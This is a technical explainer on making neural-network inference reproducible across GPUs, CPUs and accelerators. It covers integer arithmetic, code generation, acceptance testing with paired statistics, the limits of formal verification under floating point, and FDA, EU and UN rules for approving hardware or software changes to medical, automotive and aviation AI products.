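Each machine gives the same result every time, but the two machines' results differ, as many of the GPU and TPU results did in Pazienza's AlphaFold 3 study.

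How much repeatable methods slow a computation depends on the operation. NVIDIA describes its repeatable method for adding up long lists of numbers as slightly slower than its unordered one. A fixed batch size can raise a cloud service's costs, because such services usually save money by grouping whatever scans are waiting.

### Reproducible summation

Software can make different machines produce the same results by having them all add numbers in the same order. *OPEN-1B* does this with a library called RepOps, which supports CPUs as well as NVIDIA and Apple GPUs.

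The RepOps library performs operations in the same order on every chip, but its developers also had to forbid the fused multiply-add, because compilers use it on some chips and not on others. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. The library is slower than it could be because the common order isn't the fastest on every chip.

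Software can instead make the order irrelevant by using a wide accumulator, which has enough digits to hold the running total without rounding. In the example above, adding the numbers in any order would give exactly 100,000,009, which the software would round once, at the end, to 100,000,008.

NVIDIA offers a related method for summing lists of numbers on its GPUs. The software groups the inputs by size into a fixed number of ranges, three by default, and combines them in a way that doesn't depend on the GPU. Compared with the usual method, large sums take 20% to 30% longer, but the limit on rounding error is tighter. The option only covers these sums, not the convolutions that make up most of the computation in an imaging model, so switching it on doesn't make a whole network reproducible.

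Rounding differences also arise outside sums. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, notes that mathematical libraries round functions such as exponentials differently. According to *CertiSum* (2026), low-precision formats lack consistent rounding across hardware, so adding numbers in the same order on every platform may not be enough for a model that uses these formats.

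### Integer arithmetic

Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order can't matter unless a total is too large for its format. In an 8-bit model, the weights typically run from −127 to 127 and the inputs from −128 to 127, so no product is larger than 127 × 128 = 16,256. The processor adds the products in a 32-bit integer, which can hold up to 2,147,483,647. Even 131,072 of the largest products fit:

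131,072 × 16,256 = 2,130,706,432

Image models stay far below this limit. A 3-by-3 filter over 2,048 channels, for example, adds up 18,432 products.

Some floating-point steps usually remain. The software has to turn the image into integers, rescale the totals after each layer and convert the final result into scores. If one machine calculates 41.4999 during rescaling and another calculates 41.5001, the values round to 41 and 42, and the next layer receives different inputs.

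Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested how well 8-bit models agree in practice on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. The boards had three different ARM processor designs among them. They first ran a small image classifier on 1,000 images in both 32-bit and 8-bit form, then two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on two of the boards.

| Comparison | Images | Outputs that differed | Labels that differed |
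|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit small model, four boards with default kernels | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 32-bit small model, one board with two sets of kernels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 8-bit small model, all boards and kernels | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 8-bit larger models, two boards | 500 each | 0 | 0 |
| MobileNetV2, 8-bit against 32-bit | 500 | Not reported | 40 |
| ResNet50V2, 8-bit against 32-bit | 500 | Not reported | 34 |

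The first row is only weak evidence that ARM processors give the same results in 32-bit arithmetic, because every board apparently ran the same default kernel code. In the second row, changing the kernels on one board altered every output.

The fourth row is the most convincing, because the two boards probably used different instructions. The 8-bit version of ResNet50V2 ran five times faster than the 32-bit version on the newer board and no faster on the older one, as expected if only the newer board used its special 8-bit instruction. The researchers didn't confirm this by counting instructions. They also compared the values inside both networks for 50 images, and every value matched.

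Another of their experiments shows that a model has to convert its values back to integers at every layer for its results to match. When they converted only the input of the 32-bit model to 8-bit steps, the first convolution gave identical results with both sets of kernels, but the second didn't.

These results may not apply to a hospital workstation with an Intel or AMD processor. Some of these processors use an instruction that stores the sum of two products in a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. For 200 × 90 + 210 × 90, the exact total is 36,900, but the instruction returns 32,767. Kernels that pair the products differently can lose different amounts. Newer processors have an instruction that avoids this by adding in 32 bits. The study tested no Intel or AMD processors, so this explanation comes from Intel's documentation. A company should still find out which instruction its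 software uses.

### Agreeing with one another but not with the reference

The main drawback of quantization, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that it changes some of the model's decisions. The 8-bit models gave a different label from the 32-bit models on 8.0% and 6.8% of images, and the changed labels were the same on both boards. A company that compared only its products with one another would find that their decisions agreed perfectly, although about 1 in 14 decisions differed from those of the model it had evaluated.

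The study doesn't report how many of the new labels were wrong. These models sort images into 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so fewer decisions would probably change in a yes-or-no model. In the small model, 2.7% of labels changed, mostly on images where the 32-bit model's confidence was low. In a medical product, those images might contain the faint findings that matter most.

*Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, 2024) reports larger losses. Its 8-bit version of ResNet18 gave the same label as the 32-bit model on 85.80% of images. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, agreement was only 54.69%, which is so low for such an easy task that the conversion itself may have been faulty.

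Integers can be longer than 8 bits. Geyer and colleagues at Airbus also tried fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. With 13 binary digits after the point, ResNet18 gave the same label as the reference on every test image. Matching every label took 18 to 21 digits when the arithmetic cut off the extra digits instead of rounding them. A company that wants machines to agree without changing many decisions should therefore consider longer integers before settling for 8 bits. It could instead keep sensitive layers in higher precision, but any floating-point layers could bring back differences between machines.

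Karim's software uses integers for the entire calculation, with about 19 bits per weight. It replaces functions such as exponentials with lookup tables. A small language model produced identical outputs on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD server processor. On the one image tested, a segmentation model's outline matched that of its floating-point version in all 65,536 pixels.

This approach isn't faster than ordinary floating-point software, and one segmentation run still took 34 seconds after optimization. The results also depend on the batch, because the software sets the integer scale from the largest value it is processing. If a hospital processed several scans together, one unusually bright scan could change the rounding of the others. A company can avoid this by choosing the scales in advance or processing one scan at a time.

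### Generating simple code

A company can turn the trained model into a short program that contains only the operations the model needs, instead of configuring a large framework. *ACETONE* is a tool that does this for safety-critical systems, and its code is public.

Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe how the tool works:

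1. It reads the model from a file, in ONNX or another format.
2. It lists the layers so that each one comes after the layers that supply its inputs.
3. It writes C code for each layer from a template, with all memory reserved in advance.
4. It joins the pieces into one function that runs the layers in sequence.

The finished program doesn't choose kernels while it runs, so the order of operations in the code is always the same. A reviewer can trace each part of the code back to a layer, and engineers can estimate the longest time the program could take, which aviation requires. By contrast, when Gauffriau and colleagues ran a small network ten times on a GPU, each run took between 16 and 54 milliseconds.

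ACETONE's outputs are very close to the training framework's, but not identical. Gauffriau and colleagues had the same problem with their hand-written code. They couldn't find out exactly which convolution method PyTorch used, and NVIDIA's library documentation wasn't detailed enough for them to copy its methods, so an average difference of about 0.0000001 remained. The C compiler can also introduce fused multiply-adds, so the company still has to keep the compiler, its settings and the processor fixed.

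The main drawback is speed. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran a modest image network on an embedded chip with four ARM cores. Each image took 2.42 billion clock cycles on one core, or about 2.4 seconds at 1 GHz. Using all four cores reduced this by only 8%, because the tool runs each layer on a single core and two early layers took nearly 90% of the time. Keeping each layer on one core does preserve the order of addition within it. These speeds might be enough for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, but not for a pedestrian detector that receives 10 images a second.

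### Accelerators designed for certification

Faster hardware for aircraft would need a design that assessors can inspect, which rules out most commercial GPUs. One candidate is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task.

Integer circuits are usually smaller than floating-point ones, so more of them fit on a chip. Geyer and colleagues estimated that one large FPGA could process 1,106 images a second with ResNet18 in fixed point, 243 in ordinary floating point, and 144 in floating point with exact summation. They calculated these figures from the size and speed of a single arithmetic unit, so a complete system would probably be slower.

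In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) replaced the compiler for an open FPGA design that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits. The original compiler made many transformations that were hard to trace. The new one is simpler and saves the result of every step.

The design also comes with a simulator whose output matches the hardware's bit for bit. A company could therefore run its test set on an ordinary server and see exactly what the chip would output, though it would still have to show that the simulator is correct.

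In simulation, the accelerator ran LeNet-5, a very small digit-reading network, in 9.8 microseconds, not counting the time to move data in and out of memory. Engineers still have to link the layers by hand, and nobody has yet formally verified the hardware design. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues consider the aviation industry not yet ready to install dedicated accelerators, so they worked on conventional processors.

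### Choosing a remedy

The best choice depends mainly on how easily the company can repeat its evaluation and how many kinds of machine it must support. Exact integer arithmetic is particularly useful for cars because, if the data centre reproduces the chip's calculations bit for bit, the model tested in simulation is the same one the car will use.

| Product | Start with | If that isn't enough | Main cost |
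|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital workstation | One fixed configuration with deterministic settings, and a full evaluation on it | Fixed-point or other integer arithmetic, followed by a new evaluation | Spare parts and controlled updates |
| Cloud imaging service | One GPU model, a fixed batch size and deterministic settings | A separate evaluation on each GPU model, or reproducible operations where they exist | Lower throughput, and less choice when GPUs are scarce |
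| Vehicle computer | An integer model, evaluated as the new reference and simulated bit for bit | Longer integers for sensitive layers | Decisions that differ from the original 32-bit model's |
| Aircraft computer | Generated C code on a conventional processor | An open FPGA accelerator with a traceable compiler | Small, slow networks, or extra work to certify the hardware |

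## Testing the deployed model against the reference

After choosing a remedy, the company has to test whether the version it will ship agrees closely enough with the reference model. It should write down the pass criteria for this acceptance test in advance, because a team under pressure to meet a release date can find almost any result tolerable.

### The acceptance test in order

For the head-scan model, the test could run as follows:

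1. Freeze the reference and deployed models, including the converted file, thresholds and settings. Write down the tolerance, and the number and kind of flips that would fail the test.
2. Run the reference model twice, to learn how much it varies by itself.
3. Run the same scans through both models, first from saved input arrays and then from the original image files.
4. Compare the final scores, and the outputs of selected layers, with their tolerances.
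5. Count the flips in each direction.
6. Have a radiologist review each flip for possible harm.
7. Record the environment of every run: processor, driver, libraries, compiler settings, number of cores, batch size and the kernels that ran.

The company has to freeze the converted file itself, not only the conversion procedure, and ship the same file it tested. To convert a model to 8-bit integers, many tools first run a few hundred sample inputs through it to choose the step sizes. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted the image classifier ResNet-50 twice with the same tool but a different sample of 256 images each time. The two builds gave different labels on 3.4% of 7,854 test images.

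The test also has to run on the product's own chip. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer kernels agreed on all 1,000 images, while pairs with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965. The perfect 8-bit agreement between Raspberry Pi boards described earlier therefore doesn't extend to all 8-bit models. In another test, a Qualcomm chip did not use the step sizes stored in the file. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, and the software reported no error.

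Checking the tolerance doesn't replace counting flips. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, concludes that a tolerance-based test can show that differences between GPU kernels are bounded, but not that the kernels are interchangeable. Chen also notes that an earlier version of the test had been run only on kernels presumed good, so nobody knew whether its checks could fail. The company can avoid this problem by planting a fault, such as wrong padding in one layer, and confirming that the test catches it.

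In the review for harm, the radiologist should see the scan and both answers without knowing which machine gave which. A flip on a fresh bleed that needs surgery matters far more than one on a harmless speck of calcium. For a car, reviewers replay driving logs to check whether a flip delayed braking.

### Eighty changed answers with the same accuracy

Suppose the company runs 10,000 scans, one per patient, on both machines. On the workstation, 40 answers change from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

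| | Workstation right | Workstation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Server right** | 9,460 | 40 |
| **Server wrong** | 40 | 460 |

Each machine is right on 9,500 of the 10,000 scans, so both have an accuracy of 95%. But they give different answers for 80 patients, so their decision agreement is 99.2%.

The 40 improvements may not make up for the 40 new mistakes. Suppose 500 of the scans show a bleed, and the server misses 50 of them and raises 450 false alarms. If all 40 new mistakes are missed bleeds and all 40 improvements are false alarms that disappear, the workstation misses 90 bleeds and raises 410 false alarms. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 82%, but accuracy is still 95%.

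This kind of cancellation is common in real models. One of Rane's 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. It changed about 320 labels, so roughly 100 went from one wrong label to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) described the same effect in compressed language models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

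### Paired analysis

Because both machines read the same scans, the company can compare them patient by patient. This paired analysis uses only the scans where one machine is right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right, out of n scans:

change in accuracy = (c − b)/n

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n, when b and c are similar

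Here the change is zero and the standard error is √80/10,000, or 0.09 percentage points. If the company had wrongly treated the results as coming from two separate groups of patients, the standard error would have been 0.31 points.

The usual paired significance test is McNemar's, which checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Its basic statistic is:

(b − c)²/(b + c)

If 40 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic is zero, so the test finds no difference. It would also be zero if 2,000 answers had changed in each direction. The test is useful for detecting a net loss of accuracy, but it can't show that two machines give the same answers.

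A small study can fail to detect a serious loss of accuracy. Suppose the company tests 100 scans and three answers change, all from right to wrong. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* prefers this version to the exact one because it has more power. Most researchers would call this result "not significant", although the workstation was three percentage points less accurate on these scans.

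To show equivalence, the company can use the FlashSegmentator study's kind of test, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie entirely within a declared margin. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh examined had declared a numerical margin in advance. In the 10,000-scan example, the interval for accuracy runs from −0.15 to +0.15 points, so the workstation would pass with a margin of half a point. But if the 40 new mistakes are all missed bleeds, the interval for sensitivity runs from about −10 to −6 points, and the workstation would fail. The company should therefore test sensitivity and specificity separately, and also set a limit on flips.

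As in the AlphaFold 3 study, the company should separate the platform's effect from variation between runs on one machine. Imaging researchers have a similar problem when they compare two scan protocols, because radiologists disagree even when they use the same protocol. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* uses an "individual equivalence index", which is the agreement between readers using the same protocol minus their agreement when they use different ones. If two runs on the server agree on 99.5% of scans, and the server and workstation agree on 99.2%, the index for the two platforms is 0.3 percentage points.

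### How many scans are enough

Suppose the company finds no flips at all in 3,000 independent scans. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 scans, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no events doesn't prove that the harm can't occur. At a flip rate of 0.1%, a hospital group that reads 50,000 scans a year could still get 50 changed answers.

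The limit is much weaker for a rare finding, because only the scans that show it count.

| Cases without a flip | 95% upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 scans of all kinds | 0.1% |
| 150 scans with a bleed | 2% |
| 3 scans with a rare type of bleed | 63% |

The last figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/n is accurate only when n is more than about 30. To reach 0.1% for bleeds alone, the company would need 3,000 scans with bleeds. If 5% of scans show one, it would have to collect 60,000 ordinary scans or gather positive cases from hospital archives.

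A company that expects some flips can use Singh's formula to plan an equivalence test:

n ≈ 6.2 × disagreement rate / margin²

The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which one machine is right and the other wrong. If the rate is 2% for scans with bleeds, and the company wants to show that sensitivity changes by less than one point, it needs 6.2 × 0.02/0.01², or 1,240 such scans. This gives an 80% chance of passing if sensitivity hasn't changed. If sensitivity has changed slightly, the company needs more scans for the same chance.

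The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent, which video frames are not, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Suppose a car maker replays 3 million frames from 300 drives, or about 83 hours at 10 frames a second, and finds no flips. If the frames were independent, the upper limit would be one flip in a million frames. It is safer to treat each drive as one case, which gives an upper limit of 1% of drives with at least one flip. Even that may be too low if most of the drives followed the same route in good weather.

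If there are flips, the company can estimate the uncertainty in the flip rate by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random from its data and recalculating the rate. Drawing single frames would make the estimate look far more certain than it is. The study of back MRI drew whole patients, because each patient contributed several vertebrae.

### Adding low-margin cases

Because flips are most likely on low-margin scans, the company can find problems with far fewer scans if it adds those that the reference model finds hardest to decide:

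1. Run the reference model on a large pool of scans, which don't need labels.
2. Sort the scans by margin, or by distance from the threshold.
3. Select the lowest 200, and fix the list before running the deployed model.
4. Run both models on these scans and investigate every flip.

Rane tested this method with a pool of 2,000 images per model. For one 8-bit version of ResNet-50, the labels of 51 of the 200 low-margin images changed, compared with 10 of 200 random ones. Rane then applied the method to 75 conversions of four image models. Forty of these conversions changed at least 0.5% of labels on the main test set. The low-margin images exposed all 40, while random images exposed 95% of them.

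The flip rate on a low-margin set is not the rate that hospitals will see. In Rane's example it was 25.5%, but only 2.4% of the main test images flipped. A company can estimate the overall rate only by weighting each group by its share of ordinary cases. The 200 images were the lowest tenth of the pool, so:

overall rate = 0.1 × 25.5% + 0.9 × rate in the other nine-tenths

The low-margin group alone contributes 2.55 points, close to the rate on the main test set. The company needs a random sample of the other scans to estimate the second term.

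It also needs that random sample because margin is a good guide to which inputs will flip only when the conversion is sound. In two of Rane's four image models, 8-bit conversion badly reduced accuracy, and even images with fairly large margins flipped.

Other inputs should test particular steps in the deployment chain. A scan with a bright metal implant might produce a value too large for a 16-bit format, and one with an unusual resolution would test the resizing. Software can also search for inputs on which two versions of a model give different results, and *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents a tool that does this. Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit differences between platforms, so a test that uses only natural inputs is incomplete.

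### Formal verification

Each new scan will differ slightly from those the company has tested, however many it tests. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that the decision stays the same for every input in a region. The region is usually a small neighbourhood of one scan, such as all images in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in that scan by at most 1%.

A simple method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. Suppose the model reports a bleed when y is above zero, and its last step is y = 2a − b. If a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 in the region, and b from 0.1 to 0.3, then:

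lowest y = 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

Every image in the region therefore gives the same answer. If b could reach 0.9, the lowest y would be −0.1 and the method couldn't decide, because the lowest a and the highest b might never occur together. More advanced verifiers track how such values depend on each other or split the region into smaller parts.

The proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, and it covers only images close to the chosen scan. It also usually assumes exact arithmetic. The report on an annual contest between verifiers, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, acknowledges the difficulty this causes. When a verifier claims to have found an input that breaks a property, the organizers check it by running the network in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. They note that borderline cases could come out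 differently in another environment.

### When the proof doesn't cover the deployed model

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof that is correct for the ideal network can be wrong for the deployed one. For the sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from the first section, a verifier can prove that the exact result is above zero, but a processor that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0.

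More careful rounding in the verifier may not help. Many verifiers round their lower limits down and their upper limits up, so the exact answer always lies between them. But if the deployed model adds numbers in a different order from the verifier, its answer can still fall outside those limits.

To test this, Szász and colleagues built networks for reading handwritten digits whose behaviour depended on the platform. One labelled 98.11% of images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scored 98.11% in seven of eight combinations of software library, processor and batch size, and 0.11% in the eighth. They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten set-ups, on 100 images.

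| How the network was sensitive | Set-ups that failed to detect the problem |
|---|---|
| To the number format | 10 of 10 |
| To the order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| To the order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| To the order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

None of the eight combinations triggered the hardest network's bad behaviour, so the last row shows a gap in the proofs but not a failure on any tested machine. Four set-ups caught the harder network, apparently by luck, since their methods don't guarantee it.

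These networks were extreme by design, and ordinary ones seem much safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false proofs in three normally trained image models, using a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic. The search found none at the region sizes researchers normally use, and found some only in regions with a radius of about two millionths or less. This is reassuring about ordinary rounding, but a certifier would want the proof itself to rule out an unusual model, and it doesn't.

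### Restoring the guarantee

Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could work if the product's calculations are deterministic and the verifier uses the same order of addition, number format and rounding rules, but they don't offer such a verifier. This approach would suit a small network running as generated C code on a fixed processor, but it would be very hard to apply to a GPU whose library selects kernels automatically. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, because developers can bound its rounding error.

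Murray's verifier instead allows for the worst rounding error in any order of addition. It accepts an input only if:

margin − L × ε − E > 0

Here ε is the radius of the region, L is the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the input, and E is the largest possible effect of rounding. The extra term has little effect on easy tasks. For handwritten digits, it reduced the share of test images with a proof from 95.74% to 95.50%. For small colour photographs, it reduced the share from 46.12% to 18.90%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the model raised it to 32.95%.

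The method takes only milliseconds per image, but Murray tested it on fairly small networks without convolutions. It couldn't prove anything in 16-bit arithmetic, and it doesn't yet cover fused operations or hardware-specific kernels. It therefore can't verify a typical head-scan model on a hospital GPU.

Verifying the finished program would avoid the need to assume how the network computes. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code and found that, on average, they gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

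For a model with very few inputs, the company can run every possible input on the product itself, as *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes. Three inputs with 256 possible values each give about 16.8 million combinations, which would take less than five hours at a millisecond each. Exhaustive testing gives an exact answer for the real machine if the machine computes the same way every time. The method might suit a small aircraft controller, but even a 10-by-10-pixel image has far too many combinations to try.

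## Keeping approval when hardware or software changes

Suppose the head-scan software has been on sale for three years when the chip maker stops producing the workstation's GPU. Or suppose a driver needs a security patch, or a cloud provider moves the software to newer machines. The model's weights stay the same each time, but a regulator approves the whole product, and the evidence for this one came from the old platform.

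Under the rules, the test is mostly whether the change could affect safety or performance, not whether the outputs are still identical. The company usually makes the first judgement.

### US rules for changes to cleared devices

In the United States, a company needs a new clearance if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse. (The application for clearance is called a 510(k).) FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this test into four questions:

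1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the company probably doesn't need a new clearance.
2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? Again, probably no new clearance.
3. Does it add a risk of serious harm, or a new cause of one, that the cleared device doesn't already control? Does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If either answer is yes, the company should probably apply.
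4. Could it significantly affect clinical performance? If so, the company should probably apply.

The guidance classes a new compiler, driver or library as an "infrastructure" change, and software changes that support a new hardware platform as an "architecture" change. Whether either change requires a new clearance depends on its extent and its effect on the device. Because a GPU is hardware, the company should also consult the companion guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), and apply for a new clearance if either document indicates that one is needed.

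The third question is the hardest for the head-scan software. A different GPU is arguably a new cause of missed bleeds, which can kill, so the answer depends on whether the cleared product already controls that risk. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway might be a sufficient safeguard, as might a self-test that runs a few stored scans at startup and stops the program if the scores are wrong. The company should build such a test into the product before its first application, because adding a necessary safeguard later may itself require a new clearance.

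If the company decides that a change could significantly affect safety, it has to apply even if the change then passes every test. If it decides that it doesn't need to apply, but a routine test then gives an unexpected result, it has to go through the questions again.

The FDA also tells companies to compare each new version with the device it most recently cleared, not with the version before it. Otherwise, small numerical differences can add up. Suppose the tolerance is 0.005 and a company makes five platform changes, each of which moves a score by 0.004. Every change passes when compared with the previous version, but the score could end up 0.020 away from the cleared device's, four times the tolerance.

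When a company decides not to submit a new FDA application for a hardware or software change, it keeps its reasons in its own files. Even the original application may not name the parts involved, since the FDA wouldn't expect it to identify details such as the version of a printer driver. Public submissions are therefore a poor guide to how often platform changes have caused problems.

### Getting changes approved in advance

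A predetermined change control plan lets a company agree on future changes with the FDA before making them. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications, how the company will develop, validate and release them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again each time.

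The guidance is mainly about improving AI models, so the FDA might not accept a plan that covers a change of GPU. But a platform change suits such a plan well, because the company can specify the test and the pass rule years in advance. A plan might name two replacement GPUs and promise to release the software on either only if it passes a stated comparison with the cleared workstation. A plan that allowed any later GPU would be much harder to justify, because nobody can assess the effect of an unknown chip. The company should ask the FDA before relying on a plan. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that changing one after the device is on the market may require a new application.

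### The EU tests in December 2026

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the rules for changes depend on the device. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body has to approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions prescribed for use. For most other devices it assesses, the manufacturer has to tell it about planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices. Some older products can still be sold under the previous EU directives, but only if their design doesn't change significantly. The EU guidance on this, MDCG 2020-3, generally counts a major change to the operating system or another software component as significant, but not a security update.

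A new GPU can also make the company's documents wrong. If the manual lists three GPUs and the company adds a fourth, it has to change the manual and provide evidence for the fourth, even if every output is identical.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the company did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. A GPU change that lowered accuracy could qualify, unless the company had planned and assessed it from the start. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices, and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports an agreement in principle, from May 2026, to defer the deadlines for high-risk systems.

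A regulation that the European Commission adopted in May 2026 could make platform changes easier. It gives a notified body 30 days to approve a planned substantial change or decide that it needs further assessment, according to Crawford and Loh's *Europe Legislates More Formal Notified Body Processes and Timelines* (2026). The limit applies from 25 February 2027, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*.

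The other reform would let companies and notified bodies agree on change control plans in advance, much as in the United States, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. It is still a proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament was due to vote on it in December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, also has to agree.

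### Updating cars and aircraft

Engineers in both industries use change impact analysis to trace which requirements, designs and test results depend on the part that will change. They then repeat the work that the change invalidates and justify keeping the rest. If the pedestrian detector gets a new software driver, the training data and camera tests might be unaffected, but every comparison that ran on the old driver would be in doubt.

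UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021) requires a form of this analysis for software updates in countries that apply it. Before issuing an update, a car maker must check it against the last known hardware and software of the cars that will receive it. The car maker must also assess whether the update affects any approved system, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle". An assessor could reasonably cite that phrase when asking about the car's chip, although the regulation doesn't mention neural networks or set a tolerance. The definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so switching a library to a faster mode counts.

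UN Regulation No. 156 identifies the software behind each approval by a number. Two cars with different processors could carry the same number, because it describes the software. The maker therefore also needs the hardware records that the regulation requires for each update. Amendments to the regulation have been binding since 4 June 2026, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). They revise the rules for these numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

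A fleet usually contains several generations of computer, and each combination of versions is a separate platform. With three generations of chip, two driver versions and two camera types, a maker has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations to verify for every release. The maker can halve that number by requiring one driver version. It can also avoid comparing every pair of chips by comparing each chip with the same stored reference. If each chip's scores are within ε of the reference, the scores on any two chips are within 2ε of each other.

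If a new model passes on the newest chip but fails on the oldest, the maker may keep the old model on older cars and maintain both models. A 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let makers seek one approval for software in cars already on the road and another for software in new cars.

Aviation is stricter about reusing old results. Under DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, a new compiler can invalidate earlier tests if it produces different machine code. A company that changes the processor has to repeat the tests that run the software on the hardware. For a neural network, it would also have to show again that the deployed model preserves the reference model's properties.

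### One GPU replacement from start to finish

Suppose the head-scan company wants to replace its discontinued GPU with a newer one, which also needs a new driver. The figures here are invented.

The GPU, driver, math library and compiled model change, while the weights, image handling and threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The impact assessment lists different rounding and a changed default setting as new possible causes of a missed bleed. It also notes that the cleared product has a start-up self-test and that radiologists read every scan.

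**Stored reference outputs.** When the FDA cleared the product, the company saved the cleared workstation's scores for 3,000 scans, including 900 with bleeds that the workstation detected. It also saved the scores for 200 more scans with very small margins. One old workstation still works, so the company first reruns the scans on it and confirms that the scores match the saved ones exactly.

Before testing the new GPU, the company writes down four limits. The GPU passes only if it meets all four on the full set of 3,200 scans.

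| Check | Limit | First build | Corrected build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any score | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |
| Detected bleeds that the new GPU misses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New false alarms | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Longest time for one scan | 15 seconds | 7 seconds | 9 seconds |

The first build fails. One bleed scored 0.503 on the old workstation but 0.497 on the new one, so the new workstation misses it. That miss would stop the release even if every other check had passed.

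Loosening a numerical tolerance after a failure, such as by raising the limit to 0.01 and allowing one missed bleed, could require a new FDA application. The FDA called for one in a similar example, in which the maker of a surgical robot widened the limit on how far an instrument could move after a fault. The maker's analysis found that the wider limit was still safe, but the FDA wanted a new application because the change altered a safeguard against serious harm.

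The engineers find that the new library multiplies 32-bit numbers at reduced precision by default. They switch this off, rebuild the model and repeat the whole test, not just the scan that failed.

Because the first result was unexpected, the company goes through the FDA's questions again and concludes that the corrected build doesn't need a new clearance. The FDA could dispute this judgement. The evidence also has limits, because even with no misses among 900 detected bleeds, the true miss rate could still be about 0.3%. In the EU, the company updates the manual and technical documentation and checks whether it has to tell its notified body before selling the new workstation.

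The change record contains the assessment, the dated pass rule, the results of both builds, the cause of the failure, the decision and the name of the person who approved it. It is important to keep the failed result because it shows an assessor that the test can catch a real fault.

### Keeping enough to rerun a past case

If a patient dies after the software misses a bleed, an investigator will want to know what it computed that day. The company can only rerun the case if it recorded enough at the time:

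- the original image file, or its location in the hospital's archive, with a hash (a short fingerprint that reveals any later change)
- the versions and hashes of the program and compiled model
- the threshold, the other settings and any random seed
- the same platform details as in the acceptance test
- the full-precision score and the final decision.

A record containing only the result "no bleed" would not show whether the score was 0.02 or 0.4999. A record that includes the score but not the image might take up 4 kilobytes, so 50,000 scans a year would need about 200 megabytes. A car produces far too many images to keep a record for each one, so its maker might keep complete records only for the seconds around a crash or sudden braking.

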